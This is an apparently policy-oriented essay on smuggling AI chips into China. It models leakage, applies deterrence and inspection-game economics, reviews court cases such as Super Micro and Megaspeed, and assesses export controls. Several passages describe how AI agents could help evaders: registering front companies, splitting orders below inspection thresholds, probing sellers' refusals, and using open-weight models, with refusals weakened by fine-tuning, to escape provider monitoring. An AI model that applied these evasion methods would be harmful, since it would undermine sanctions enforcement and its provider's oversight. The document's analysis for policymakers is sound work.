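*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes similar hiring by one cell, whose online workspaces a researcher had talked their way into. The cell recruited a woman with no technical skills as a "caller" because she spoke good English, and it had other people to do the programming. Within days she had a false persona and an interview with a client's chief executive.

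Accomplices don't seem hard to find, however. A man in Nashville ran a laptop farm for about a year and received $15,100, while the companies involved paid more than $250,000 for the work. Gerut reports that he was one of at least nine Americans whom courts have sent to prison since last year. Even so, the security company CrowdStrike found that the scheme doubled in volume during 2025, and identified 45 of its operations in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier. These figures include only what CrowdStrike detected, but they look more like steady expansion than like growth that is no longer limited by the need for people.

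Ordering chips through a front company may take fewer people than a remote worker scheme, because the company has to convince a reseller for a few weeks, whereas a remote worker has to keep up the deception every day for months. But the workers also pay to use other people's social media accounts because those accounts have years of genuine history, and a company that an AI agent registered last week has no such history, however good its website looks. Arnold suggests that AI could maintain dormant shell companies until a network needs them, which would solve this problem for an evader who planned years ahead.

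### Shared patterns and logs

One objection to Arnold's forecast is that companies created by the same system may resemble one another. FATF describes a bank that noticed odd transactions and asked the company behind them for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background closely resembled one in a forgery from another customer, whom the bank had already classed as high-risk. Investigators also look for supposedly unrelated customers who use the same device.

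The chance of such a match rises faster than the number of companies. A network of *n* companies contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten companies make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a visible detail. An investigator who could compare all the companies would have a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one match among ten and a 71 per cent chance among fifty. To keep the risk with fifty companies as low as with ten, the agents would have to make a match between any given pair about 27 times less likely.

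They might manage it, since AI is good at varying names, addresses and writing styles. Arnold cites an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston warning that systems for creating false identities can learn from their mistakes and produce more of what works. But repeating what works also creates a pattern. To learn, the system also has to find out which companies failed and why, and it learns very little when a bank closes an account without giving a reason.

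A harder problem for investigators is that hardly anyone can compare all fifty companies. Each reseller and bank sees only its own customers, and privacy laws restrict what banks in different countries can tell one another. If the fifty companies approach fifty different sellers, nobody is in a position to compare any two of them.

Agents also leave records. To run a scheme for weeks, an agent needs notes on which company told which story to which seller, and police who seized the computer would have a map of the entire network. An evader could have the notes deleted early, but the agents might then contradict themselves. Human networks keep incriminating records too. According to the FBI, most North Korean IT workers have to record their screens so that their superiors can monitor them all day.

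### Refusals and open-weight models

The company that runs an AI model may see more of a scheme than any bank. If a broker used a commercial agent, its provider could refuse the work, close his account and report him to the authorities. The provider will notice more when the AI handles more of the scheme. A request for a website for a new Malaysian cloud company is ordinary, but an agent that runs the whole scheme needs suspicious instructions, such as an order to obtain 256 chips for a barred buyer through a chain of front companies. Monitoring by providers should therefore hinder AI-enabled evasion more than AI-assisted evasion.

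Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and someone who runs it on their own computers has no outside company to refuse or log their requests. Further training can also weaken the model's built-in refusals. Some criminals can instead buy ready-made tools from others. Arnold mentions a $200 language model for phishing, deepfakes and ransomware.

Running the model privately hides the evader from the AI company, but the bank, the company registry and the reseller still keep records, and any resemblance between the front companies can still be detected. The evader also needs computing power. Arnold proposes that cloud companies check the identity of anyone who rents enough of it to run networks of agents, which would make evasion harder for a small broker without his own hardware.

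It would make little difference to the AI developer in Shenzhen, which could lend the broker a few of the servers it already owns. Chip controls can't do much to stop that either, because an agent that writes emails and fills in forms needs only a handful of chips.

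## Calculating what automation does to leakage

AI agents can do most of a smuggler's correspondence and paperwork but none of the physical work, so their effect on leakage depends on which kind of work was limiting the smuggler. A small model illustrates the size of this effect, using invented figures except where a source is given.

### Orders and crates

Evaders place a certain number of orders a year. Some of these pass every check, and each successful order brings in a certain number of chips. The physical route, meaning the warehouse crews, drivers, carriers and receivers, can handle only so many chips a year. Leakage is whichever quantity is smaller:

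leakage = the lesser of (orders × chance of passing × chips per order) and physical capacity

With 1,000 chips in each order, the model gives these results:

| Illustrative case | Orders | Chance of passing | Chips that pass the checks | Physical capacity | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 0.3 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Automated, no physical limit | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300,000 | Unlimited | 300,000 |
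| Automated, with the limit | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Automated, stricter checks | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Automated, much stricter checks | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |

If the crews can't handle more crates, placing ten times as many orders only doubles leakage. Automation also changes what enforcers should work on. When smugglers work by hand, halving the chance of passing halves leakage, while halving the physical capacity changes nothing. Once they automate, halving the capacity halves leakage, and halving the chance of passing has no effect. An agency that then cut the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.1 would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that checks are useless.

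Air freight capacity is unlikely to limit chip smuggling. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) calculate that an Airbus A380 could carry about 550 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers by weight, or about 4,400 chips. Moving 60,000 chips would therefore take about 14 flights and 300,000 about 68, which is very little traffic for a large cargo airport. The limit is more likely to be the number of people willing to relabel crates, sign false customs forms or receive the goods in Hong Kong.

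Grunewald and Aird also built the published model most similar to this one. In one of their scenarios, shell companies place small orders with Nvidia's distributors in Asia and the Middle East. The inputs are 21 distributors, growth of 1.7 times by 2025, a 60 per cent chance that a distributor will sell to a shell company, three shell companies per distributor and 100 chips for each, less about 2 per cent lost on the way. Multiplying these central values gives roughly 6,300 chips a year, though the published simulation gave 1,500, with a range of 10 to 190,000. In their other scenario, two front companies that run real cloud services buy 8,000 chips each and divert 80 per cent of them. Overall, they forecast 5,500 smuggled chips in 2025 if smugglers aimed for large quantities.

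Epoch AI has since put the number smuggled in 2025 at 280,000, about fifty times the forecast. The size of orders probably explains much of the error. The Super Micro case alone involves about 80,000 chips, which the defendants allegedly sent through a single intermediary. If most leakage comes from a few enormous buyers, agents that place many small orders would add a second channel but do little to expand the main one. The limit of 60,000 in the table is also only a simplifying assumption, since smugglers probably moved several times that many before anyone automated.

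The number of orders also affects the chance of passing. Grunewald and Aird expected about 36 distributors, so 1,000 orders would mean about 28 for each. They thought shell companies would arouse suspicion if they made up more than about a third of a distributor's customers. If each order came from a different shell company, each distributor would therefore need at least 84 customers to hide them. An evader might do better to use agents to make orders smaller. A thousand orders for 100 chips each, with a 30 per cent chance of passing, would yield the same 30,000 chips as before. If small orders attract less attention and 60 per cent pass, the yield would be 60,000.

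Enforcers can lower an illicit order's chance of getting through by adding checks. If the order has a two-thirds chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, about 30 per cent of such orders pass three checks and 4 per cent pass eight. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly argues for combining methods, because evaders can get round any single one but the costs of doing so compound. It also concedes that most of its methods rely on documents or materials from the exporter or the chips' owner, who could falsify them. An agent that forges one consistent set of papers might therefore pass several checks with it, and a fourth check on paperwork would add much less than it would if the checks were independent.

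### Faster openings and faster replacements

Suppose that opening a new route takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on paperwork. If agents do the paperwork 20 times faster, it takes three days and the whole job takes 43, which is about 2.3 times faster. Even instant paperwork would make the job only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40 days remain. The gain depends much more on paperwork's share of the time than on the agents' speed. With agents that are 20 times faster, the whole job speeds up 1.4 times if paperwork takes 30 per cent of the time, and nearly seven times if it takes 90 per cent.

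Jones (2026) makes the same point about whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He argues that growth can't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest. He adds that weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Export controls share this weakness because a smuggler needs only one careless seller, though every step of his route still has to work.

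Routes also close when investigators find them. The share of time a route works is its average life divided by the sum of that life and the time it takes to replace it. The table shows two illustrative routes. The middle columns assume that agents speed up replacement by the same 2.3 times, and the last column assumes instant replacement, which gives the most that automation could add.

| Illustrative route | Working before | Replacement time with agents | Working after | Gain from instant replacement |
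|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts 6 months, takes 3 to replace | 67 per cent | 1.3 months | 82 per cent | 1.5 times |
| Lasts 3 months, takes 9 to replace | 25 per cent | 3.9 months | 44 per cent | 4 times |

Automation therefore weakens enforcement most where it relied on takedowns. An agency that used to keep a route shut for nine months of every twelve could lose much more than one whose targets already recovered quickly, as Garantex's operators did. If operators could replace a route instantly, no number of raids would reduce the time a route is open, although police could still seize any chips they found.

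Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to replace shell companies easily even without AI. A front that runs a real cloud service is harder to replace because it needs staff, software and space in a data centre, and AI agents could do only some of the work of setting that up. These fronts also handle the largest orders, so taking them down should remain worthwhile for longer than it does for shell companies.

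### What automation does to the price

At the top of the resale range that Epoch AI gave, a chip that costs $30,000 from the maker resells for double that, or $60,000. If paperwork makes up 10 per cent of the $30,000 markup, eliminating that cost lowers the resale price by $3,000, or 5 per cent.

Ten per cent may be too high. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers' extra costs for staff, offices, legal fees and shipping come to about $4,700 a chip when shell companies buy in small quantities, and $580 when a cloud company buys in bulk. Shipping accounted for less than a dollar. For an H100 that costs $35,000 and resells for double, eliminating all of these costs would lower the resale price by 7 per cent in the first case and under 1 per cent in the second. These figures are rough because the inputs were mostly intuitions, and the range for the $4,700 estimate runs from $93 to $410,000.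 But clerical work would have to cost many times their estimate to explain a doubled price.

The rest of the markup is presumably profit, payment for the risk of arrest, and the effect of scarcity. When scarcity sets the price, a smuggler who saves $3,000 on clerks can keep the money. If the price fell by much more than 5 per cent, that would suggest that more chips were arriving or that smugglers had become less afraid of arrest.

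### Deterrence when failure is cheap

The model so far treats the number of orders as fixed, but people decide whether to break the law partly by what might happen to them. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), proposed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and other factors such as what the person could earn legally. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the calculation is simple once the punishment is converted into money:

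expected gain = profit − chance of conviction × punishment

A broker who would make $1 million on a deal might consider the likely punishment equivalent to losing $5 million. With a 25 per cent chance of conviction, he would lose $250,000 on average, so he would decline. If AI agents handled the correspondence and the chance fell to 10 per cent, he would gain $500,000 on average. To make him as reluctant as before, a court would have to raise the punishment to the equivalent of $12.5 million.

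Harsher sentences may not fully make up for a lower chance of conviction. Becker showed that equal percentage changes in the chance of conviction and the punishment have the same effect only on people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction. He noted a widespread belief that certainty deters offenders more than severity does, which would mean that offenders tend to like risk. If smugglers do, enforcers who become less able to catch them would have to raise sentences by more than the broker's example suggests. A broker whom American courts can't reach may ignore the sentences.

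Most failed orders don't lead to a conviction. Grunewald and Aird did not expect that distributors would generally alert BIS when they turned away a suspicious buyer. The evader then loses only the cost of the attempt, which automation reduces to almost nothing. At the illustrative markup of $30,000 a chip, one eight-chip server brings in $240,000. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth $12,000 on average. That is enough to justify spending $200 on an AI agent, but not $20,000 on staff time. An order for 1,000 chips, with a markup of $30 million, was worth attempting at either cost. Cheaper attempts therefore matter most for small orders, which strict checks used to discourage as well as block.

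### When inspectors respond

Becker treats the chance of conviction as something the authorities can choose, whereas in an inspection game the inspector and the evader each respond to what the other is likely to do. Researchers first developed these games in the 1960s to analyse arms control (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

Suppose that inspecting an order costs an agency $1,000 and that catching an illicit one is worth $20,000 to it. If more than 5 per cent of orders were illicit, the agency would gain by inspecting them all, and evaders would stop. If fewer were, the agency would stop inspecting and evaders would return. The only stable rate of illicit orders is 5 per cent, which does not depend on the penalty. Tsebelis (1990) used this reasoning in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* to argue that higher penalties reduce enforcement and leave the amount of crime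 unchanged.

By the same arithmetic, splitting orders could be very effective. If agents divide each illicit order into ten, and catching one part is worth a tenth as much, the stable rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent. If they divide it into forty, each catch is worth $500, half the cost of the inspection. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) proves that in such a case the agency never inspects and nobody spends anything on complying. A real agency might still inspect if it believed that one small order could lead it to the whole network.

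Other economists have disputed Tsebelis's conclusion about penalties. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed that it fails if the police can announce an inspection policy and keep to it. Franckx found that small changes in fines do not affect the rate of offending but that large ones can change behaviour. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using findings mostly from British studies and concluded that severity may affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

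The ability to keep to an announced policy also matters when inspections are scarce. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods for a possible violation, and an evader who can count the visits. In the simplest case there are two shipments and one inspection, and being caught costs the evader as much as success would earn him. The inspector should check the first shipment with a probability of one third. If he always checked the first, the evader would wait for the second, and if he never did, the evader would use the first. The evader then gains on average a third of the value of a successful violation, whichever shipment he uses.

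With ten shipments and still only one inspection, von Stengel's formula gives a one in eleven chance of a check on the first shipment and an average gain of nine elevenths for the evader. More shipments per inspector would therefore help evaders a lot, even without better forgeries. But if the inspector can commit in advance to the random schedule, the evader does best to obey the law as long as any inspections remain.

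Both results assume that the game ends when the inspector catches a violation, because a known offender then faces much closer surveillance. But an evader whose agents register a new company the next morning can start again unless the inspector recognises him.

### Learning by probing

Evaders also learn from inspections what inspectors look for. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Chile that tested ways to enforce the annual September ban on selling hake, which protects the fish while it breeds. Officials visited markets to penalise sellers, and researchers sent people posing as shoppers to find out who still sold hake. Sellers adapted by hiding their stock, or by putting it on ice and claiming it was caught in August.

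Predictable visits had relatively little effect. More frequent visits backfired because sellers learned the inspectors' routine sooner. Less frequent, unpredictable visits cut sales substantially, even after accounting for fish that sellers hid.

Chip sellers can't fully copy this remedy. The Chilean officials decided how many visits the fishmongers could learn from, whereas an evader applying to distributors decides how many refusals to collect. If one of 20 details in an application triggers a refusal, an agent could identify it in five attempts by changing half of the details not yet ruled out each time. This could take only days if the seller replied quickly. Real checks combine many details with a clerk's judgement, so the search would take longer. A seller could make the results less reliable by refusing some applications at random, but that would also turn away honest customers.

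How much an evader can learn depends on how much the chance of passing varies between sellers. An average chance of 0.05 could mean that every seller stops 95 per cent of illicit orders, or that 95 per cent of sellers stop all of them and the rest stop none. In the second case, an agent that tries every seller once finds the careless ones, and from then on nearly all of its orders pass. Among 36 distributors, about two would be careless, and leakage would depend on how many chips those two could supply before Nvidia or BIS noticed their sales.

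### The inputs that decide the result

Physical capacity makes the largest difference. Run by hand, the illustrative route that works 25 per cent of the time delivers 7,500 of 30,000 chips a year. Automation brings ten times the orders and faster replacement. If crews can still handle only 60,000 chips, the route then delivers about 26,000, or 3.5 times as many as by hand. If they can handle all 300,000, it delivers about 131,000, more than seventeen times as many.

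Nobody has published an estimate of this capacity. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 suggests how much the existing routes carried, but not how much more they could have carried. Black-market prices rose in June 2026 after a freeze at customs, which suggests that crossing the border was a constraint at the time. But smugglers who can offer five times the price can probably recruit more people, so the constraint may last only until they do.

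The chance of passing is also unknown, although sellers could measure part of it by counting the suspicious orders they refuse. Indictments sometimes include dates that investigators could use to work out how long front companies last, but they cover only companies that were caught. The detection rate has the largest effect on estimates of present leakage, but it matters less here because it does not by itself change how many times larger leakage becomes when smugglers automate.

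## Judging controls on chips that must be shipped

Court cases show what smugglers had to do to get AI chips into China, and therefore how much of that work AI agents could have done. The sample is biased, because successful smugglers don't appear in court, and most of the allegations are untested. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. These have led to guilty pleas and judgments, but a court has excluded key evidence in one.

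| Case | Scale | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees and a broker | $2.5 billion of servers bought, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China in a few weeks | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed | About 136,000 chips imported; Nvidia's audit could not find about 50,000 | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List |
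| Houston network | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Guilty pleas from one man and his company |
| EarthMade Computer | Over $300 million of servers | Owner charged |
| Taiwanese B300 case | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Nine people indicted |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Two orders for 1,250 servers in total, both of which failed | Three people charged |

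### Super Micro

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 on behalf of Chinese customers. Two of the defendants, Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, and Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly told Company-1 what to order. The third, Willy Sun, was allegedly a broker and "fixer". The servers allegedly went to Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

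The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China from late April to mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure. They say "massive quantities" went there overall, but they don't claim that all $2.5 billion did.

The $510 million figure also gives a rough idea of how fast a smuggling route can work. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the $2.5 billion, or roughly $250,000 per eight-chip server. At that price, $510 million in around three weeks comes to about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. A route that kept up this pace for a year would carry about as many chips as Epoch AI thinks all smugglers brought into China in 2025. The defendants may have been hurrying to beat the Biden administration's worldwide licensing framework, which was due to apply from 15 May, so the pace may not have been sustainable.

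As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

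In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and the real machines were already in China. That December the conspirators allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. A surveillance camera recorded them. According to EconoTimes, Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

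Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang has not appeared. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

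AI could have written the leases and emails, but it could not have built or labelled thousands of replicas, and it would not have had a co-founder's authority to get a shipment released. If the allegations are true, that authority mattered more than the quality of the forgeries, because the company's staff were already suspicious of the orders.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is more ambiguous. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, from its launch in 2023 to November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited by Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia's audit located roughly 86,000 of them, though Nvidia now says it has accounted for nearly all the rest.

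Tom's Hardware reports that US officials became suspicious partly because Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. This is fairly simple to check using electricity demand. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 136,000 chips need about 200 megawatts. Someone could forge a lease for a site of that size, but the local power company will know whether it supplies one.

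The check was slow to have consequences. The American investigation began in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. According to Anadolu Agency's *US investigating Alice Huang, Singapore's Megaspeed in Nvidia chip case* (2026), the Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales records that year, before the Justice Department took over. Singapore's police have found no offence, but inquiries continue.

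BIS finally added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had done business with Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that investigators are also looking into personal ties between former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang and Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang.

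A week later Reuters reported that Megaspeed's internal records listed $13.3 billion of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, including deals with the Alibaba subsidiary (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026)). That is almost three times the value of the recorded imports. The difference doesn't measure smuggling, because a contract may cover hardware that never arrived, and the customs records cover only two countries up to November 2025. Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba from data centres in South-East Asia, which was generally lawful at the time.

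AI would have made little difference to Megaspeed, because it had billions of dollars to spend and ran real data centres, so it looked like the kind of customer Nvidia wanted. If it did divert chips, the check that failed was on who owned and controlled the company. Good lawyers already hide owners behind layers of companies, though AI can help do this too.

### American companies as buyers

Several smugglers bought chips through companies in the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Officials seized more than $50 million of chips and cash. In the Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, "Sandkyan". AI could have invented the brand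 and filled in the customs forms, but the scheme would still have needed buyers, a warehouse and workers to relabel the chips.

On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending over $300 million of servers to China. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 EarthMade bought servers with false documents about who would use them, then sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. Prosecutors say a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that those servers had gone to a Chinese buyer. This may be how investigators learned of the scheme, though prosecutors haven't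 said so.

AI could have helped EarthMade more than it could have helped Super Micro's insiders. In ten months, EarthMade received $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies rarely need hundreds of AI servers, and a careful bank might have asked why they were paying for them. An AI agent could have set up a more plausible payer, such as a cloud company with a website and invoices that matched the order. But a new front company would have lacked the history with suppliers that EarthMade had as an established reseller.

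A scheme in Florida used a weaker disguise. Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, bought chips for China but never completed a property deal. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the scheme sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two further attempts to send faster chips. AI would have been most useful here, because a chatbot could have suggested a better cover than an estate agency and written years of plausible records for it.

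### Two orders that sellers refused

Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English allegedly started working together in May 2023. That October, English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, supposedly for a buyer in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained controlled chips. The seller's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes the supplier they approached as a hardware company in California.

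Paperwork doesn't seem to have held the group back. When Kelly told English about another company that had a convincing website and financial records, English allegedly replied that he had faked the same things for his own company weeks before. Better forgeries might have got the order through, but the group's main problem was finding a seller that would accept it. AI agents could have approached many more sellers, but only for small orders, because few companies can supply 750 AI servers and those that can have the most reason to check where the servers go.

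Much of the published evidence comes from messages between the defendants. In one, Zheng told Kelly not to mention China because it would draw the government's attention. A broker's instructions to AI agents could provide the same kind of evidence.

### Insiders and customs officers in Taiwan

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan, because customs officers detected irregularities, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

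The group allegedly made fake websites and forged papers to make it look as if the servers were in use at a Taiwanese site. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* calls the method "documentary rather than technical", and AI could do most of that work. But prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure", because he allegedly authorised the release of the chips. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

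Prosecutors also describe a rule that the seller's staff must visit a customer's site if the customer orders more than eight high-end servers. A broker with AI agents could divide 130 servers into 17 orders of eight or fewer, each from a different company, without triggering a visit. The broker might then not need an insider to approve the sale or replicas to show inspectors.

This is probably the most valuable thing AI could do for a chip smuggler, but it gets harder at large scale. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought about 10,000 servers, enough for 1,250 orders of eight. Each order would need its own company, with a bank account, a delivery address and some reason to want AI servers. The 36 or so distributors that Grunewald and Aird expected would each have about 35 new customers, all ordering just under the threshold. Automation therefore helps most with schemes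 of dozens or hundreds of servers. Larger schemes would probably still need a complicit seller or a company as substantial as Megaspeed.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS is small for the job. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Even that budget would be smaller than the value of the servers that allegedly went from Company-1 to China in about three weeks. Congress has approved an extra $44 million for BIS and provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland.

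Few officers work where the chips change hands. In 2023 CNAS reported that one BIS officer was responsible for checks in all of South-East Asia and Australia. If an officer can visit 100 buyers a year, checking the 1,250 companies in the example above would take more than 12 years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. BIS can send extra staff for an important case, as it did for Megaspeed, but someone first has to recognise that the case is important.

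Tips from the public fill some of this gap. Singapore's fraud investigation into sales of Nvidia servers began with an anonymous tip (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors accuse two men of deceiving Dell and Super Micro about where the servers would go, in a fraud worth about $250 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for semiconductor technology that went illegally to China. More than four fifths of that came from two cases that didn't involve smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials has to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology.

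The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the goods. Becker's formula suggests that a fine on that scale would not deter a smuggler who doubles his money. If a batch of servers costs $10 million and sells for $20 million, he makes $10 million. A 25 per cent chance of a $20 million fine costs him $5 million on average, so he still expects to make $5 million. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, since conspiring to break the export control law carries a sentence of up to 20 years. That threat is weaker for people who stay out of reach of American police, as Chang has so far.

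Most investigations also take years, according to David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut quotes. Lui was arrested about two years after the last of his alleged shipments, so the buyer would have had two years' use of the chips when they were most valuable.

### What changed in late 2026

The November licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries moves a government check to before the chips leave. In one American case, shipments left with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors noted that neither destination required a licence at the time. Company-1 would now need a licence if it is in any of the five countries. An official who saw all its applications together could ask why its orders were growing so fast, and neither Liaw nor Chang could have overruled them.

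The rule leaves some of the known routes open. Sixteen of the Taiwanese servers went directly to China and eight went through Japan, which is not among the five countries. The exemption for companies with an American parent may be another gap, since the Houston, Tampa and EarthMade cases all involved companies in the United States. A broker could have an AI agent register an American parent company instead of applying for a licence. BIS could respond by looking closely at new parent companies, and the reports that exporters must file on exempt sales will at least help it decide which ones to check.

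Officials are also paying more attention to Nvidia. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in the company's checks on its customers. On 30 November Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board, according to EconoTimes. Huang was due to appear before the House on 1 December and at a Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December.

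Nvidia says that its checks have led to prosecutions and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. It knows better than anyone how many chips each customer has bought, but it also earns money from every sale, including sales to customers who later turn out to be fronts. It decided to stop selling to Megaspeed only after that company had imported tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia also has an interest in looser rules, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the government's January decision to allow H200 sales to China followed lobbying by Huang. A compliance officer who reports to the board could make it harder for a sales manager to approve an order without proper checks, but the officer would still work for the seller.

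### Are the controls failing?

Critics of the present system can point to the size of the leaks and the people behind them. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls, argues that the government relies too heavily on companies to police their own sales. The Super Micro allegations support this view, since compliance staff raised the alarm and senior colleagues allegedly overrode them. Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors grey markets for chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good".

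Defenders of the controls compare China's computing power with what it might have had. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips are about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 9 per cent of the worldwide total of about 22 million. Without the smuggled chips, its share would have been about 6 per cent.

Before the controls tightened, China's share of purchases was much larger. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had brought in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had acquired a fifth of the world's computing power, it would have had about 4.4 million H100e, more than twice its actual total. The comparison is rough because the other destinations account for part of Nvidia's figure, Chinese companies rent chips abroad to make up some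 of the shortage, and China's own government has kept out chips that Washington would allow. But the gap is so large that smuggling has probably replaced only part of the computing power that the controls blocked.

Both sides can therefore be right. The court cases suggest that some determined buyers can get thousands of chips, while the national totals show that China as a whole has fewer than it wants. The controls are close to useless for stopping one military laboratory from obtaining 400 chips, as the Tampa case shows, but they still help limit how many leading AI models Chinese companies can train and serve.

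### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Another objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. A Chinese AI company that could freely buy from Nvidia would have little reason to struggle with a slower chip and unfamiliar software from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If it has to use Huawei's chips, its payments and its engineers' complaints help Huawei improve them. On this view, each year of controls reduces the influence the United States will have over China in later years.

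Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The first figure is a forecast and the second is a plan, so neither counts finished chips. On paper, a 910C is about four fifths as fast as an H100, so 600,000 would add about 480,000 H100e to China's 2 million. That is a large increase for China, but small next to what Nvidia supplies to the rest of the world.

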